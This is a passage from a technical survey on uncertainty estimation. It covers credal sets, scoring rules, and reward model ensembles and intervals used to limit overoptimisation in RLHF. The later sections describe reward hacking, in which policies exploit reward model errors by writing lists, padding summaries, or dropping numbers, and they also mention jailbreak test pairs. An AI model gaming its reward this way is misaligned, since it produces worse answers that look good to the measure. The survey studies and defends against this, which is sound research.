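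The main step of their proof compares two forecasters. One believes that the probability of rain is exactly 0.7, and the other is completely ignorant, with a set of 0 to 1. The ignorant forecaster must do at least as well by reporting "0 to 1" as by reporting 0.7, under every probability in the set, including 0.7. The precise forecaster must do at least as well by reporting 0.7 as by reporting "0 to 1" if the probability is 0.7. The two reports must therefore have the same expected score at 0.7. The same argument works for every other probability, so an honest, precise forecast never has a higher expected score than reporting "0 to 1", and no score can strictly reward honesty for both forecasters.

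Any score that satisfies even the weak requirement must be the same for all reports that rule nothing out, so 0.7, "0.6 to 0.8" and "0 to 1" all get the same score. Singh and colleagues conclude that this holds for every report, which is slightly too strong, because a score can still penalize a forecaster for ruling out something that then happens.

They summarize earlier results that reached similar conclusions for continuous scores. Seidenfeld and colleagues proved in 2012 that such a score must either weaken the reward for honesty or let more precise forecasts dominate some imprecise ones. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler pointed out in 2015 that this can reward false precision. Schoenfield showed in 2017 that the scores either become trivial or fail to calibrate in natural decision problems.

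False precision appears as soon as a forecaster uses a particular rule to resolve the disagreement among members. Take a cautious forecaster whose set is 0.6 to 0.8 and whose score is squared error. If the true probability is p, a forecast of q has an expected error of

p(1 − 2q) + q²

For any q above 0.5, the worst case in the set is p = 0.6, and q = 0.6 minimizes the error there. The forecaster's best single number is therefore 0.6. It would also be 0.6 for a set of 0.6 to 0.9, so the upper end of the set can't be recovered from the forecast.

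### Randomizing the decision maker's rule

In Singh and colleagues' solution, the person who will use the forecast helps elicit it. This decision maker has an aggregation rule for combining the members of a set, such as averaging them or taking the worst case. If the forecaster knows the rule, it resolves the disagreement among members. But the forecaster then cares only about the aggregate, so many different sets earn the same reward. If the rule is to take the midpoint, "0.6 to 0.8" and "0.5 to 0.9" both become 0.7. They prove that, when the forecaster's reward is a share of the decision maker's utility, the same problem affects every rule that the forecaster knows and that respects unanimous preferences among the members.

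The decision maker should therefore reveal only a probability distribution over rules and draw one after receiving the report. For a forecast of rain, the procedure could work like this:

1. The decision maker announces that a weight w will be drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. The forecaster reports a lower bound a and an upper bound b.
3. The decision maker draws w and uses the probability q = (1 − w)a + w·b.
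4. After the outcome is known, the forecaster pays a penalty equal to the squared error of q.

Suppose the forecaster's real bounds are l and u, and let d = a − l and e = b − u be the misstatements. If the forecaster combines the real bounds with the same weight w, the expected extra penalty for misreporting is

(d² + d·e + e²) / 3

The extra expected loss is zero only if the forecaster reports both bounds truthfully. A forecaster whose set is 0.6 to 0.8 expects to lose an extra 0.0033 by reporting the single probability 0.7, and an extra 0.0133 by reporting 0.6.

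The general theorem shows that, for any number of labels, an honest set is the unique best report, up to sets with the same mixtures. It requires a distribution that gives every weighting a chance of being drawn. The forecaster must also agree to judge each possible report with the decision maker's random weights. This is a substantial assumption, because the point of a credal set is to avoid weighting its members.

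The theorem also requires each distribution over labels to have its own best action. Singh and colleagues describe a finite list of actions, and no finite list can meet this requirement. For example, if the only decision is whether to carry an umbrella, and the threshold for carrying one is a 0.1 chance of rain, then reports of "0.2 to 0.3" and "0.6 to 0.8" always lead to the same action and the same reward. Stating a probability and being penalized by the squared error meets the requirement because there are infinitely many probabilities to state.

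Even when these conditions hold, the score doesn't measure how good a classifier's sets are. Each real label comes from one true probability, whatever the classifier believes. When scored against real labels, an interval of width v has an expected penalty v²/12 higher than its midpoint alone, so every classifier can improve its expected score by collapsing each interval to its midpoint. Training on this score would remove the imprecision, much as training on losses for second-order distributions does. The result is about eliciting beliefs a forecaster already has, and Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work.

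### Testing sets against labels

Ordinary labels can still show that a credal set is wrong. If the set contains the true distribution for every input, the share of threats in any group of messages must lie between the average lower and average upper probability, apart from sampling error. Suppose a classifier outputs a range of 0.6 to 0.9 for each of 1,000 messages. If the ranges are correct, the expected number of threats is at least 600, and finding only 500 would be more than six standard deviations too few. Finding 750 would be consistent with the ranges but would not confirm them, because the true probability could be 0.5 for half of the messages and 1 for the other half, both outside the range.

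A stricter check is whether the set contains a calibrated predictor, meaning that one can choose a member of the set for each input so that the chosen probabilities are calibrated. Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues proposed a statistical test for set-based outputs in 2025. A test of this kind can split the labelled cases into two halves. The tester uses the first half to learn how to mix the ensemble members for each input, by minimizing a proper scoring rule, and the second half to measure the mixture's calibration error. To estimate how much error chance alone would produce, the tester repeatedly draws artificial labels from the mixture's probabilities and recalculates the error. The test rejects the set if the real error is larger than 95% of the simulated errors.

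Such a test has the advantage of needing only one label per input. But wide sets pass too easily. If a classifier's sets always include the overall label frequencies, they contain a calibrated predictor, the one that outputs those frequencies for every input. Rejection is also ambiguous, because the tester may have failed to find the right mixture. And when a set passes, a user still doesn't know which member to use for a new input.

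Evaluators therefore need to consider size along with coverage or calibration. With relative likelihood, lowering α can only enlarge the set, so coverage rises and the bounds become less informative. Comparing methods over the full range of α is fairer than comparing them at one setting. *Epistemic Deep Learning* proposes a single metric that adds the distance between the set and the true label to an adjustably weighted measure of the set's size. A single metric makes it easier to choose a model, but the weight has to come from the application. The impossibility theorem implies that no fixed weight makes the metric strictly reward honest sets.

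### Learning from imprecise annotations

All of these methods start from ordinary labels or label frequencies. Wang and Chau instead give the classifier a credal set as the label for each training case. An annotator might say only that an image has at least a 70% probability of showing a cat, and a credal label can express this directly.

Since most data sets don't contain such statements, Wang and Chau derive credal labels from the share of annotators who chose each label. Suppose 35 of 50 annotators choose "cat", 10 choose "dog" and 5 choose "deer". The largest share is used as a lower bound, so the credal label contains every distribution that gives "cat" at least 0.7. The other 0.3 can go to any label, including "cat".

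The classifier has two output layers on top of a shared network. For each image, the pessimistic layer learns from the admissible distribution that makes its loss largest, and the optimistic layer from the one that makes its loss smallest. If both layers output (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the pessimistic target is (0.7, 0, 0.3), which puts the free 0.3 on the label with the lowest predicted probability. The optimistic target is (1, 0, 0). At prediction time, the credal set consists of the two outputs and their mixtures. The distance between the outputs is the uncertainty score, and their midpoint is the probability forecast.

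If the network could fit the cat image separately from all others, the pessimistic loss would be lowest at (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) and the optimistic loss at (1, 0, 0). The distance between these two distributions is 0.3, which equals the share of annotators who disagreed with the majority. The final set would not include the actual shares, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), because it does not reflect how the minority split between "dog" and "deer".

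The uncertainty score therefore measures disagreement more than lack of evidence. A single annotator produces a credal label with one member, which represents complete certainty. If a thousand annotators split evenly between two labels, the credal label is very wide, even though the true shares are known almost exactly. Wang and Chau call this uncertainty epistemic, but by the definition in the first section most of it is aleatoric.

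They also prove a bound on the expected logarithmic loss of the midpoint forecast. Apart from the usual terms for limited data and imperfect training, it contains a penalty for imprecision. If no logit exceeds A in absolute value, the penalty is

2A · average of (1 − largest annotator share)

With A = 10 and an average largest share of 0.9, the penalty is 2 nats. A uniform guess over ten labels has a loss of only 2.3 nats, so the bound barely constrains performance here. The bound is also guaranteed only if every credal label contains the true distribution. This condition fails whenever the largest observed share overestimates the true one, which happens about half the time. Wang and Chau acknowledge that labels from a finite number of annotators need not satisfy it.

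The experiments are more encouraging. The table compares the method with an ensemble of five networks trained directly on the same label frequencies or softened labels. Accuracy after rejection is the same average described earlier for decalibration.

| Training labels | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators, 10 classes | Two-layer credal classifier | 87.0% | 2.9% | 97.1% |
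| | Ensemble | 87.0% | 4.3% | 96.9% |
| Another network's predictions, 100 classes | Two-layer credal classifier | 77.2% | 10.6% | 90.6% |
| | Ensemble | 72.7% | 29.9% | 86.5% |
| Lightly smoothed labels, 100 classes | Two-layer credal classifier | 79.3% | 2.7% | 93.4% |
| | Ensemble | 80.3% | 9.1% | 93.8% |

Matching an ensemble with a single network saves computation. In the second comparison, however, the researchers had deliberately softened the other network's predictions, so the ensemble learned to be underconfident, while the optimistic layer pulled the credal classifier's midpoint back towards certainty. This probably explains the large gap in ECE.

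Wang and Chau also rank the methods by a combined score, and their classifier usually comes first. The score rescales each measure so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1. In the third setting, an evidential network has an accuracy of 26.3%, so all the other methods get nearly the same rescaled accuracy. The separate measures are more informative, but they evaluate only the midpoint and the ranking of images by uncertainty. None of them measures how often the predicted credal set contains the annotators' distribution, though the human annotations would allow an approximate check.

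## Reward model ensembles and reward intervals

A classifier's mistakes on unusual inputs may do little harm if those inputs are rare. Rarity doesn't limit the harm from a reward model's mistakes in the same way, because training a language model on its scores favors the responses it overrates. Past a certain point, this overoptimisation, also called reward hacking, makes the responses worse even as their reward keeps rising.

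Uncertainty estimates offer a possible defence. The developer can lower the reward for responses whose scores are uncertain, so that the language model gains less from exploiting likely errors. This only works if the estimated uncertainty is high where the reward model makes errors.

### How optimization finds errors

Measuring overoptimisation requires knowing the true quality of many responses, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true quality. They used it to label the preferred response in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained and validated smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those pairs. Finally, they optimised responses against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

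They used two kinds of optimization. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, called the policy in this context, to raise its average reward. In both cases, the KL divergence measures how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the original one. For best-of-n it is about

log n − (n − 1)/n

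which is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

The gold reward first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain from best-of-n sampling closely followed

R(d) = d(a − b·d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

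Responses selected for high scores on a noisy measure are, on average, worse than their scores suggest. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response whose proxy reward is 2 above average then has an expected true reward only 1 above average. But this kind of noise can't make the expected true reward fall as the proxy reward rises, so the decline that Gao and colleagues observed must have another cause. One possible cause is that features that correlate with quality in the training data stop doing so in the extreme responses that optimization selects.

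Methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also describes these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a simple law for the best achievable gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K. In an idealized model where the rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed, the gain grows roughly like

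√min(log M, K)

The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. If the gain is proportional to √log M, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons takes 1,000⁴ comparisons, or a trillion. The upper bound holds for any way of using the comparisons, so within this model an ensemble can approach the bound but not exceed it.

They tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain across ten training runs. Plain log M explained 99.0%, which is too close to distinguish the two in that experiment, although √log M fit better for the larger proxies.

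### Penalizing disagreement

Disagreement between ensemble members can signal uncertainty about a reward, as it can about a label. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the members' rewards. The table shows the result of each rule for a response to which five members assign rewards of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −3.

| Rule | Formula | Combined reward |
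|---|---|---|
| Mean | average of the members | 1 |
| Worst case | lowest member | −3 |
| Variance penalty | average − λ · variance, with λ = 0.5 | −1 |

If another response gets 0.5 from every member, the mean still ranks the first response higher, while the other two rules rank the second higher. Those two rules produce a pessimistic reward, which is lower where the reward model is uncertain.

Coste and colleagues used a gold model of 7 billion parameters and, in their main experiments, proxy models of 44 million parameters. To mimic the frequent disagreement among human annotators, they also ran a version with 25% of the gold model's labels flipped. The five ensemble members started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, and differed only in the order of the data and the initial weights of the layer that outputs the reward.

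In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, all three rules improved the final gold reward over a single reward model, by about 30% without label noise and about 75% with it. With noisy labels, the mean rule still led to overoptimisation, but the two pessimistic rules did not.

Under reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the KL divergence, to keep the policy near its starting point. With either pessimistic rule, a penalty weight of 0.01 was enough to prevent overoptimisation and did not notably reduce performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which did reduce performance.

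Disagreement between ensemble members helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, this disagreement grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean reward, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. Training on the mean moved the policy towards responses on which the members disagreed, as one would expect if the policy were exploiting whichever members overestimated the reward.

### Errors that all members share

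Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seed. They fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. They compared "pretrain ensembles", whose members have different pretraining seeds, with "finetune ensembles", whose members share one pretrained model. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, continuing a dialogue as a helpful assistant, and writing factually consistent news summaries.

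The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. The largest models averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, they ranked a different one first more than half the time. Similar accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore weak evidence that two reward models will affect a policy in similar ways.

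Ensembles helped, and pretrain ensembles helped more. In best-of-n sampling on the Reddit task, a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to the starting policy's output for the following shares of prompts:

| Reward model used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Finetune ensemble, mean | 87.3% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 90% |

The rule for combining rewards made less difference. The mean usually performed best or nearly best, and the worst-case rule generally did worse. This suggests that having diverse ensemble members matters more than how their disagreement is penalized.

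The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated part of the evaluation with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on that data. The second evaluation confirmed that ensembles helped, but it revealed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

They also identified five ways in which the trained policies had drifted far from the preference data, and the ensembles prevented none of them:

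- Assistant answers in list format rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that Reddit summaries shared with the original post also doubled.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became much shorter.
- These news summaries also left out most specific numbers.

The reward models all gave higher scores to the same changes, so disagreement among them gave no warning. For example, annotators had slightly favored longer summaries, and every model extended this preference to lengths that rarely occurred in the data.

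Adding members to an ensemble doesn't remove the error they share. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, all independent and with variance 1. The average of five members has an error variance of 1 + 1/5 = 1.2, and the average of a hundred still has 1.01. The spread between members depends only on the individual parts, so it is the same however large the shared error is.

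The two studies' results differ partly because they use different ground truths. Coste and colleagues tested whether small reward models could imitate a larger one, and added random errors to the larger model's labels. Human preferences also contain systematic tendencies, which every member of an ensemble can learn and exaggerate. Coste and colleagues' finding that pessimism "practically eliminates" overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling therefore probably doesn't carry over to human feedback, although the improvement over a single reward model does.

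Pretraining several models is too expensive for most developers, so much of the later work focuses on cheaper ensembles. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes one network with three linear output layers, or heads, each giving its own reward. This design reached a gold reward similar to that of three separate models. A more flexible design gives each member its own LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen network. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which adapters were less prone to reward hacking than linear heads. Members share a pretrained network in both designs, so these ensembles have the limitation that Eisenstein and colleagues found in finetune ensembles.

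### Deriving the pessimistic reward

Coste and colleagues chose their three rules because these had worked in other areas of machine learning. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show that all three are special or approximate cases of one formula. The paper is purely theoretical.

The derivation treats the reward r of a response as uncertain, with a distribution p. For an ensemble, p gives equal weight to each member's reward. Now imagine an adversary who can replace p with any distribution Q in order to make the expected reward as low as possible, but who must pay β times the KL divergence between Q and p. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

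r_pess = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q‖p) }

To find it, let C = E_p[exp(−r/β)] and define a new distribution

Q*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / C

which shifts weight from high rewards to low ones. Substituting Q* into the definition of the KL divergence gives

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q‖p) = β · KL(Q‖Q*) − β log C

The last term doesn't depend on Q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the adversary's best choice is Q = Q*. Therefore

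r_pess = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

Suppose eight members of an ensemble give a response a reward of 2, and the other two give it −2. The mean is 1.2. With β = 1, the pessimistic reward is

−log(0.8 · e^(−2) + 0.2 · e^2) = −log 1.586 = −0.46

The adversary raises the weight on the two critical members from 20% to 93%. This lowers the expected reward to −1.73, and adding the adversary's penalty of 1.27 brings the total to −0.46.

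The three rules correspond to different values or approximations of the formula. For large β, one can expand it as a series:

r_pess = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of p, and κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is negative when the distribution has a long tail of low rewards. As β grows, only the mean remains. Stopping after the second term gives the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β), and this approximation is exact if p is normal.

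For small β, the lowest reward dominates the average of the exponentials. With k members and a lowest reward of r_min, the formula always satisfies

r_min ≤ r_pess ≤ r_min + β log k

so it approaches the worst-case rule as β goes to zero.

The comparison below applies the exact formula and the variance penalty to the ensemble of eight and two, which has a sample variance of 25.6/9 = 2.84.

| β | Exact pessimistic reward | Mean − variance/(2β) |
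|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −4.49 |

At β = 1 the variance penalty is too mild, because it doesn't account for the tail of low rewards. At β = 0.25 it produces a reward of −4.49, far below the reward from any member. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that no distribution over the members' rewards can justify such a value.

They nevertheless recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because the finer shape of p can't be estimated from a few members. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five members. But the exact formula can be computed directly from the members' rewards and never leaves their range, so it seems the safer choice when β is small. However, its result tends to be too high when there are few members. If a fifth of all the reward models one might train would give a response −2 and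 the rest 2, then about a third of five-member ensembles would contain only models that give 2, and would assign the response a reward of 2 with no uncertainty.

#### Choosing β

Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the weight on the KL penalty already used in reinforcement learning, so λ = 1/(2β) needs no separate tuning. They note that β and the KL weight have different roles and need not be equal. Experiments by Coste and colleagues suggest that they often shouldn't be. A KL weight of 0.01 would imply λ = 50, but they report results with λ = 0.1 for reinforcement learning and 0.5 for best-of-n sampling. The success of their variance penalty therefore supports the form of the rule but not the proposed coefficient.

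The derivation also doesn't show that pessimism is the right response to uncertainty. Under a Bayesian treatment of the same training objective, Hahami and colleagues obtain

β log E_p[exp(r/β)]

which raises the reward of uncertain responses. In the example with β = 1, it gives 1.78 instead of −0.46. Pessimism follows from assuming an adversary, and the argument for that assumption is that optimization behaves somewhat like one, since it seeks out responses whose rewards are too high.

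For any β, the formula depends on how well p represents the real uncertainty. If all ten members give a reward of 2 to an answer padded with needless lists, the pessimistic reward is still 2.

### From reward intervals to preference bounds

Some methods report an interval for each reward instead of a single pessimistic value. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing such methods, builds the interval from an estimated reward r and an uncertainty u:

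lower = r − c·u and upper = r + c·u

The constant c sets the interval's width. For an ensemble, r is the mean of the members' rewards and u is their standard deviation. Developers can use the intervals to penalize responses with uncertain rewards or to choose which comparisons people should label.

Rewards have no natural unit, so bounds on the probability that people prefer one response to another are easier to interpret. Let σ now denote the function from the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a reward difference into a preference probability. For responses y and y',

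lower bound = σ(lower(y) − upper(y'))

upper bound = σ(upper(y) − lower(y'))

The lower bound combines the least favorable reward for y with the most favorable one for y', and the upper bound does the reverse.

These bounds can be much too wide. Suppose one member gives the two responses rewards of 3 and 1, and another gives them 1 and −1. Both differences are 2, so both members imply a preference probability of 0.88. But the rewards for the first response range from 1 to 3, and those for the second from −1 to 1. Using these ranges as the intervals gives bounds of σ(1 − 1) = 0.50 and σ(3 + 1) = 0.98, even though the members agree exactly on the preference probability.

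This happens because each member's rewards for a prompt include an arbitrary constant. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this constant also makes the minimum and the median meaningless. If one member's rewards for a prompt are all 10 points lower than the other members', the minimum will almost always come from that member, so the ensemble behaves like a single model.

Their remedy is to centre the rewards by adding a small penalty to the training loss for each compared pair:

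η · (r(preferred) + r(rejected))²

The first member's rewards add up to 4, so its penalty is 16η. Subtracting 2 from both rewards removes the penalty without changing their difference. Both members then give 1 and −1, the intervals shrink to single points, and both bounds become 0.88. Whenever each member's two rewards add up to exactly zero, the bounds from the ranges equal the lowest and highest probabilities any member gives.

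Centring works less well with more than two responses, because one constant per prompt can't make the rewards in every pair add up to zero. Suppose one member's centred rewards for three responses are 2, −1 and −1, and another's are −2, 1 and 1. Both members rate the second and third responses as equal, but the rewards for each of these responses range from −1 to 1, so the bounds on the preference between them run from 0.12 to 0.88. Calculating each member's reward difference before taking the range would avoid this problem.

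### Four ways to get an interval

*RewardUQ* compares four methods. Each starts from a pretrained language model that turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers z, called an embedding.

| Method | Source of the uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Head ensemble | 20 small networks that each turn the same fixed embedding into a reward |
| Adapter ensemble | 8 LoRA adapters, each with its own reward head |
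| Monte Carlo dropout | 20 random dropout masks applied to one fine-tuned language model, whose change in response probabilities implies a reward |
| Bayesian linear head | a distribution over the weights of a single reward head |

The Bayesian linear head doesn't need several models. The reward is θ·z, a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, and the weights θ start with a normal prior centred on zero. After finding the best-fitting weights, the method approximates the updated distribution by a normal one whose spread depends on how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away. This is called a Laplace approximation, and in *RewardUQ* it gives

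u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the training comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses, and λ is now the strength of the prior. If there is one feature, λ = 1, and the feature differs by 1 in each of 100 comparisons, then H is 101. The uncertainty is 0.10 for a response with a feature value of 1 and 1.0 for a response with a value of 10. The uncertainty grows as the embedding moves away from zero, whereas ensemble members may agree no matter how unusual the input is.

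The full Laplace approximation multiplies each comparison by a weight of at most 1/4. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in omitting these weights to save computation. Omitting them at least halves the uncertainty wherever the data outweigh the prior, so the result isn't a true Bayesian interval.

The Bayesian head has its own version of the arbitrary constant. H contains only differences between embeddings, so features that are the same for both responses to a prompt never add to it. The uncertainty about their weights stays as large as in the prior, even though those weights don't affect which response is better. Computing the uncertainty of a comparison from z − z' would cancel these features, but *RewardUQ* computes uncertainty separately for each response.

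### How RewardUQ measures quality

The first measure is ordinary accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. The second is the expected calibration error of the preference probabilities. A third, the expected bound calibration error, applies the same idea to the bounds. It sorts the comparisons into bins by their lower bounds and computes

EBCE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · max(average lower bound_m − observed frequency_m, 0)

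If the lower bounds in a bin average 0.7 but people preferred the response in only 60% of cases, the bin's error is 0.1. If they preferred it in 75%, the error is zero. Swapping the two responses turns a lower bound into an upper bound, so the same measure works for both.

Like wide credal sets, very wide bounds pass this test easily, and bounds of 0 and 1 always have an error of zero. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a ranking score that rewards useful confidence. A prediction counts as confident if the two reward intervals don't overlap, which means that the preference bounds exclude 0.5. Let w be the accuracy, CT the share of all comparisons that are confident and correct, and CF the share that are confident and wrong. The score is

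CT / (w + α(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + αw)

with α = 0.2. At α = 0 the score considers only how confidence differs between correct and wrong predictions, and at α = 1 it is simply CT − CF.

The score prevents wide bounds from winning, but it can favor intervals that are too narrow. The following invented reward models are all 80% accurate:

| Intervals | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Ranking score |
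|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Selective | 40% | 4% | 0.37 |
| Zero width | 80% | 20% | 0.40 |

The selective intervals cut the error rate among confident predictions from 20% to 9%, but they score lower than using no intervals. Tuning for each method began by discarding settings with a calibration error above 0.05 or a bound calibration error above 0.01. This rule excludes zero-width intervals if the model's point probabilities are overconfident, but not if they are well calibrated.

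### What the comparison found

The researchers tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a data set with about 62,000 training comparisons, and tested it on the benchmark RewardBench. They also trained on two other data sets, with about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. They started from general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters whose developers had already fine-tuned them as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. They tested the adapter and dropout methods only up to 4 billion parameters because these methods take more computation.

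The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings but did worse than the head ensemble when trained on UltraFeedback. The choice and size of the starting model mattered more than the method. The Bayesian head and the head ensemble, which both rely on a fixed embedding, did much better when the starting model was already a reward model. With a general starting model, they did worse than the two methods that adapt the language model itself. Larger models scored higher, but with diminishing returns.

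The researchers conclude that most earlier studies started from general models when better choices were available. This is sensible advice for a developer who can download a good reward model, but the result is less informative as a comparison of uncertainty methods, because the fine-tuned models had also learned from millions of additional human preferences. Part of their higher score comes from better accuracy rather than better intervals.

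The methods differed less in calibration. On the two models examined in detail, every method had a calibration error below 0.1 and a bound calibration error below 0.01. Across all settings, the bound calibration error was typically below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter general model.

*RewardUQ* evaluated uncertainty estimates without reinforcement learning, to separate their quality from the many other choices that affect training. This is a reasonable first step, but the responses in RewardBench are fixed and do not come from a policy trained against the reward model. Within each configuration, all the estimates also come from a single pretrained model, the situation in which Eisenstein and colleagues found the least diversity. A method could therefore rank first on this benchmark and still give a narrow interval and a high reward to the formulaic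 lists that a policy learns to write.

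## Reward models that output a distribution of scores

Ensembles measure how much reward models' scores for a response differ. Annotators also disagree about responses, and more training data won't make them agree. Suppose 60% of people gain 1 from a response and 40% lose 10, while a neutral response affects nobody. The average effect is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, yet 60% of annotators choose the first response over the neutral one. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on these choices gives the first response a reward about 0.41 higher than the neutral one, because σ(0.41) = 0.60.

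Some reward models represent such disagreement by outputting a distribution of scores for each response. Whether the distribution can show the loss of 10 depends on the training data.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. It can be the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator followed, or a random lapse of judgement. They describe an imaginary chatbot for college admissions whose customers mostly have high incomes. Most customers prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training on the customers' choices removes information that a minority badly needs.

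They prove that ordinary preference learning ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. The Borda count of a response is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the available responses, with a share of 1/2 for the comparison with itself. The proof sets the derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss to zero. If p(a, c) is the share of people who prefer a to c, and the loss has a minimum, the fitted rewards r satisfy

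Σ_c σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ_c p(a, c)

for every response a. The left side is larger for responses with higher rewards, and the right side is the Borda count times the number of responses. The two rankings must therefore agree. This assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give each response any reward.

The result can differ from both the average utility and the majority's choice, as in this example from their proofs:

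| Response | Utility for 60% of people | For 30% | For 10% | Average | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

X has the highest average, and 60% of people prefer it to each alternative. Y still gets the highest reward because 90% of people prefer it to Z. Without Z in the data, X would get the highest reward.

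The Borda count uses only each person's ranking, so a utility loss of 10 counts the same as a loss of 0.1 if no other response ranks between the two being compared. This sometimes helps, since averaging utilities would let a few people with extreme preferences dominate. But it also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who prefers Y to X and X to Z can help Y by claiming to prefer Z to X.

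Ordinary preference learning does rank responses by average utility if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response, and the noise meets a mild technical condition. In the opening example, the noise doesn't have the same distribution for both responses, because opinions vary about one and not the other.

### Learning distributions from comparisons

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a distribution of utilities for each response. The mean-and-variance version outputs a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The probability that response a beats response b is then

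Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Training minimizes the logarithmic loss on the observed choices. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the probability is 0.92. Raising one of them to 2 lowers it to 0.69. The model can therefore account for inconsistent choices by increasing the spread.

The categorical version outputs probabilities for ten evenly spaced utilities between 0 and 1. It calculates the probability that a beats b by summing the probabilities of all pairs in which a's utility is higher, then adding half the probability of a tie.

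Both versions treat the two utilities as independent draws, although the same annotator judges both responses. Suppose half of annotators value response a at 1 and the other half at 0, and everyone values response b at 0.1 more than a. Everyone then prefers b, but independent draws from the correct distributions would favor b only 75% of the time. The model therefore has to learn incorrect distributions to fit the annotators' choices.

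The main experiment used a data set from Anthropic in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on it. At first the models could infer from the prompt which objective the annotator had used, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the other objective. They then collected 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot produce harmful content. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the harmful response gets the higher score.

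| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
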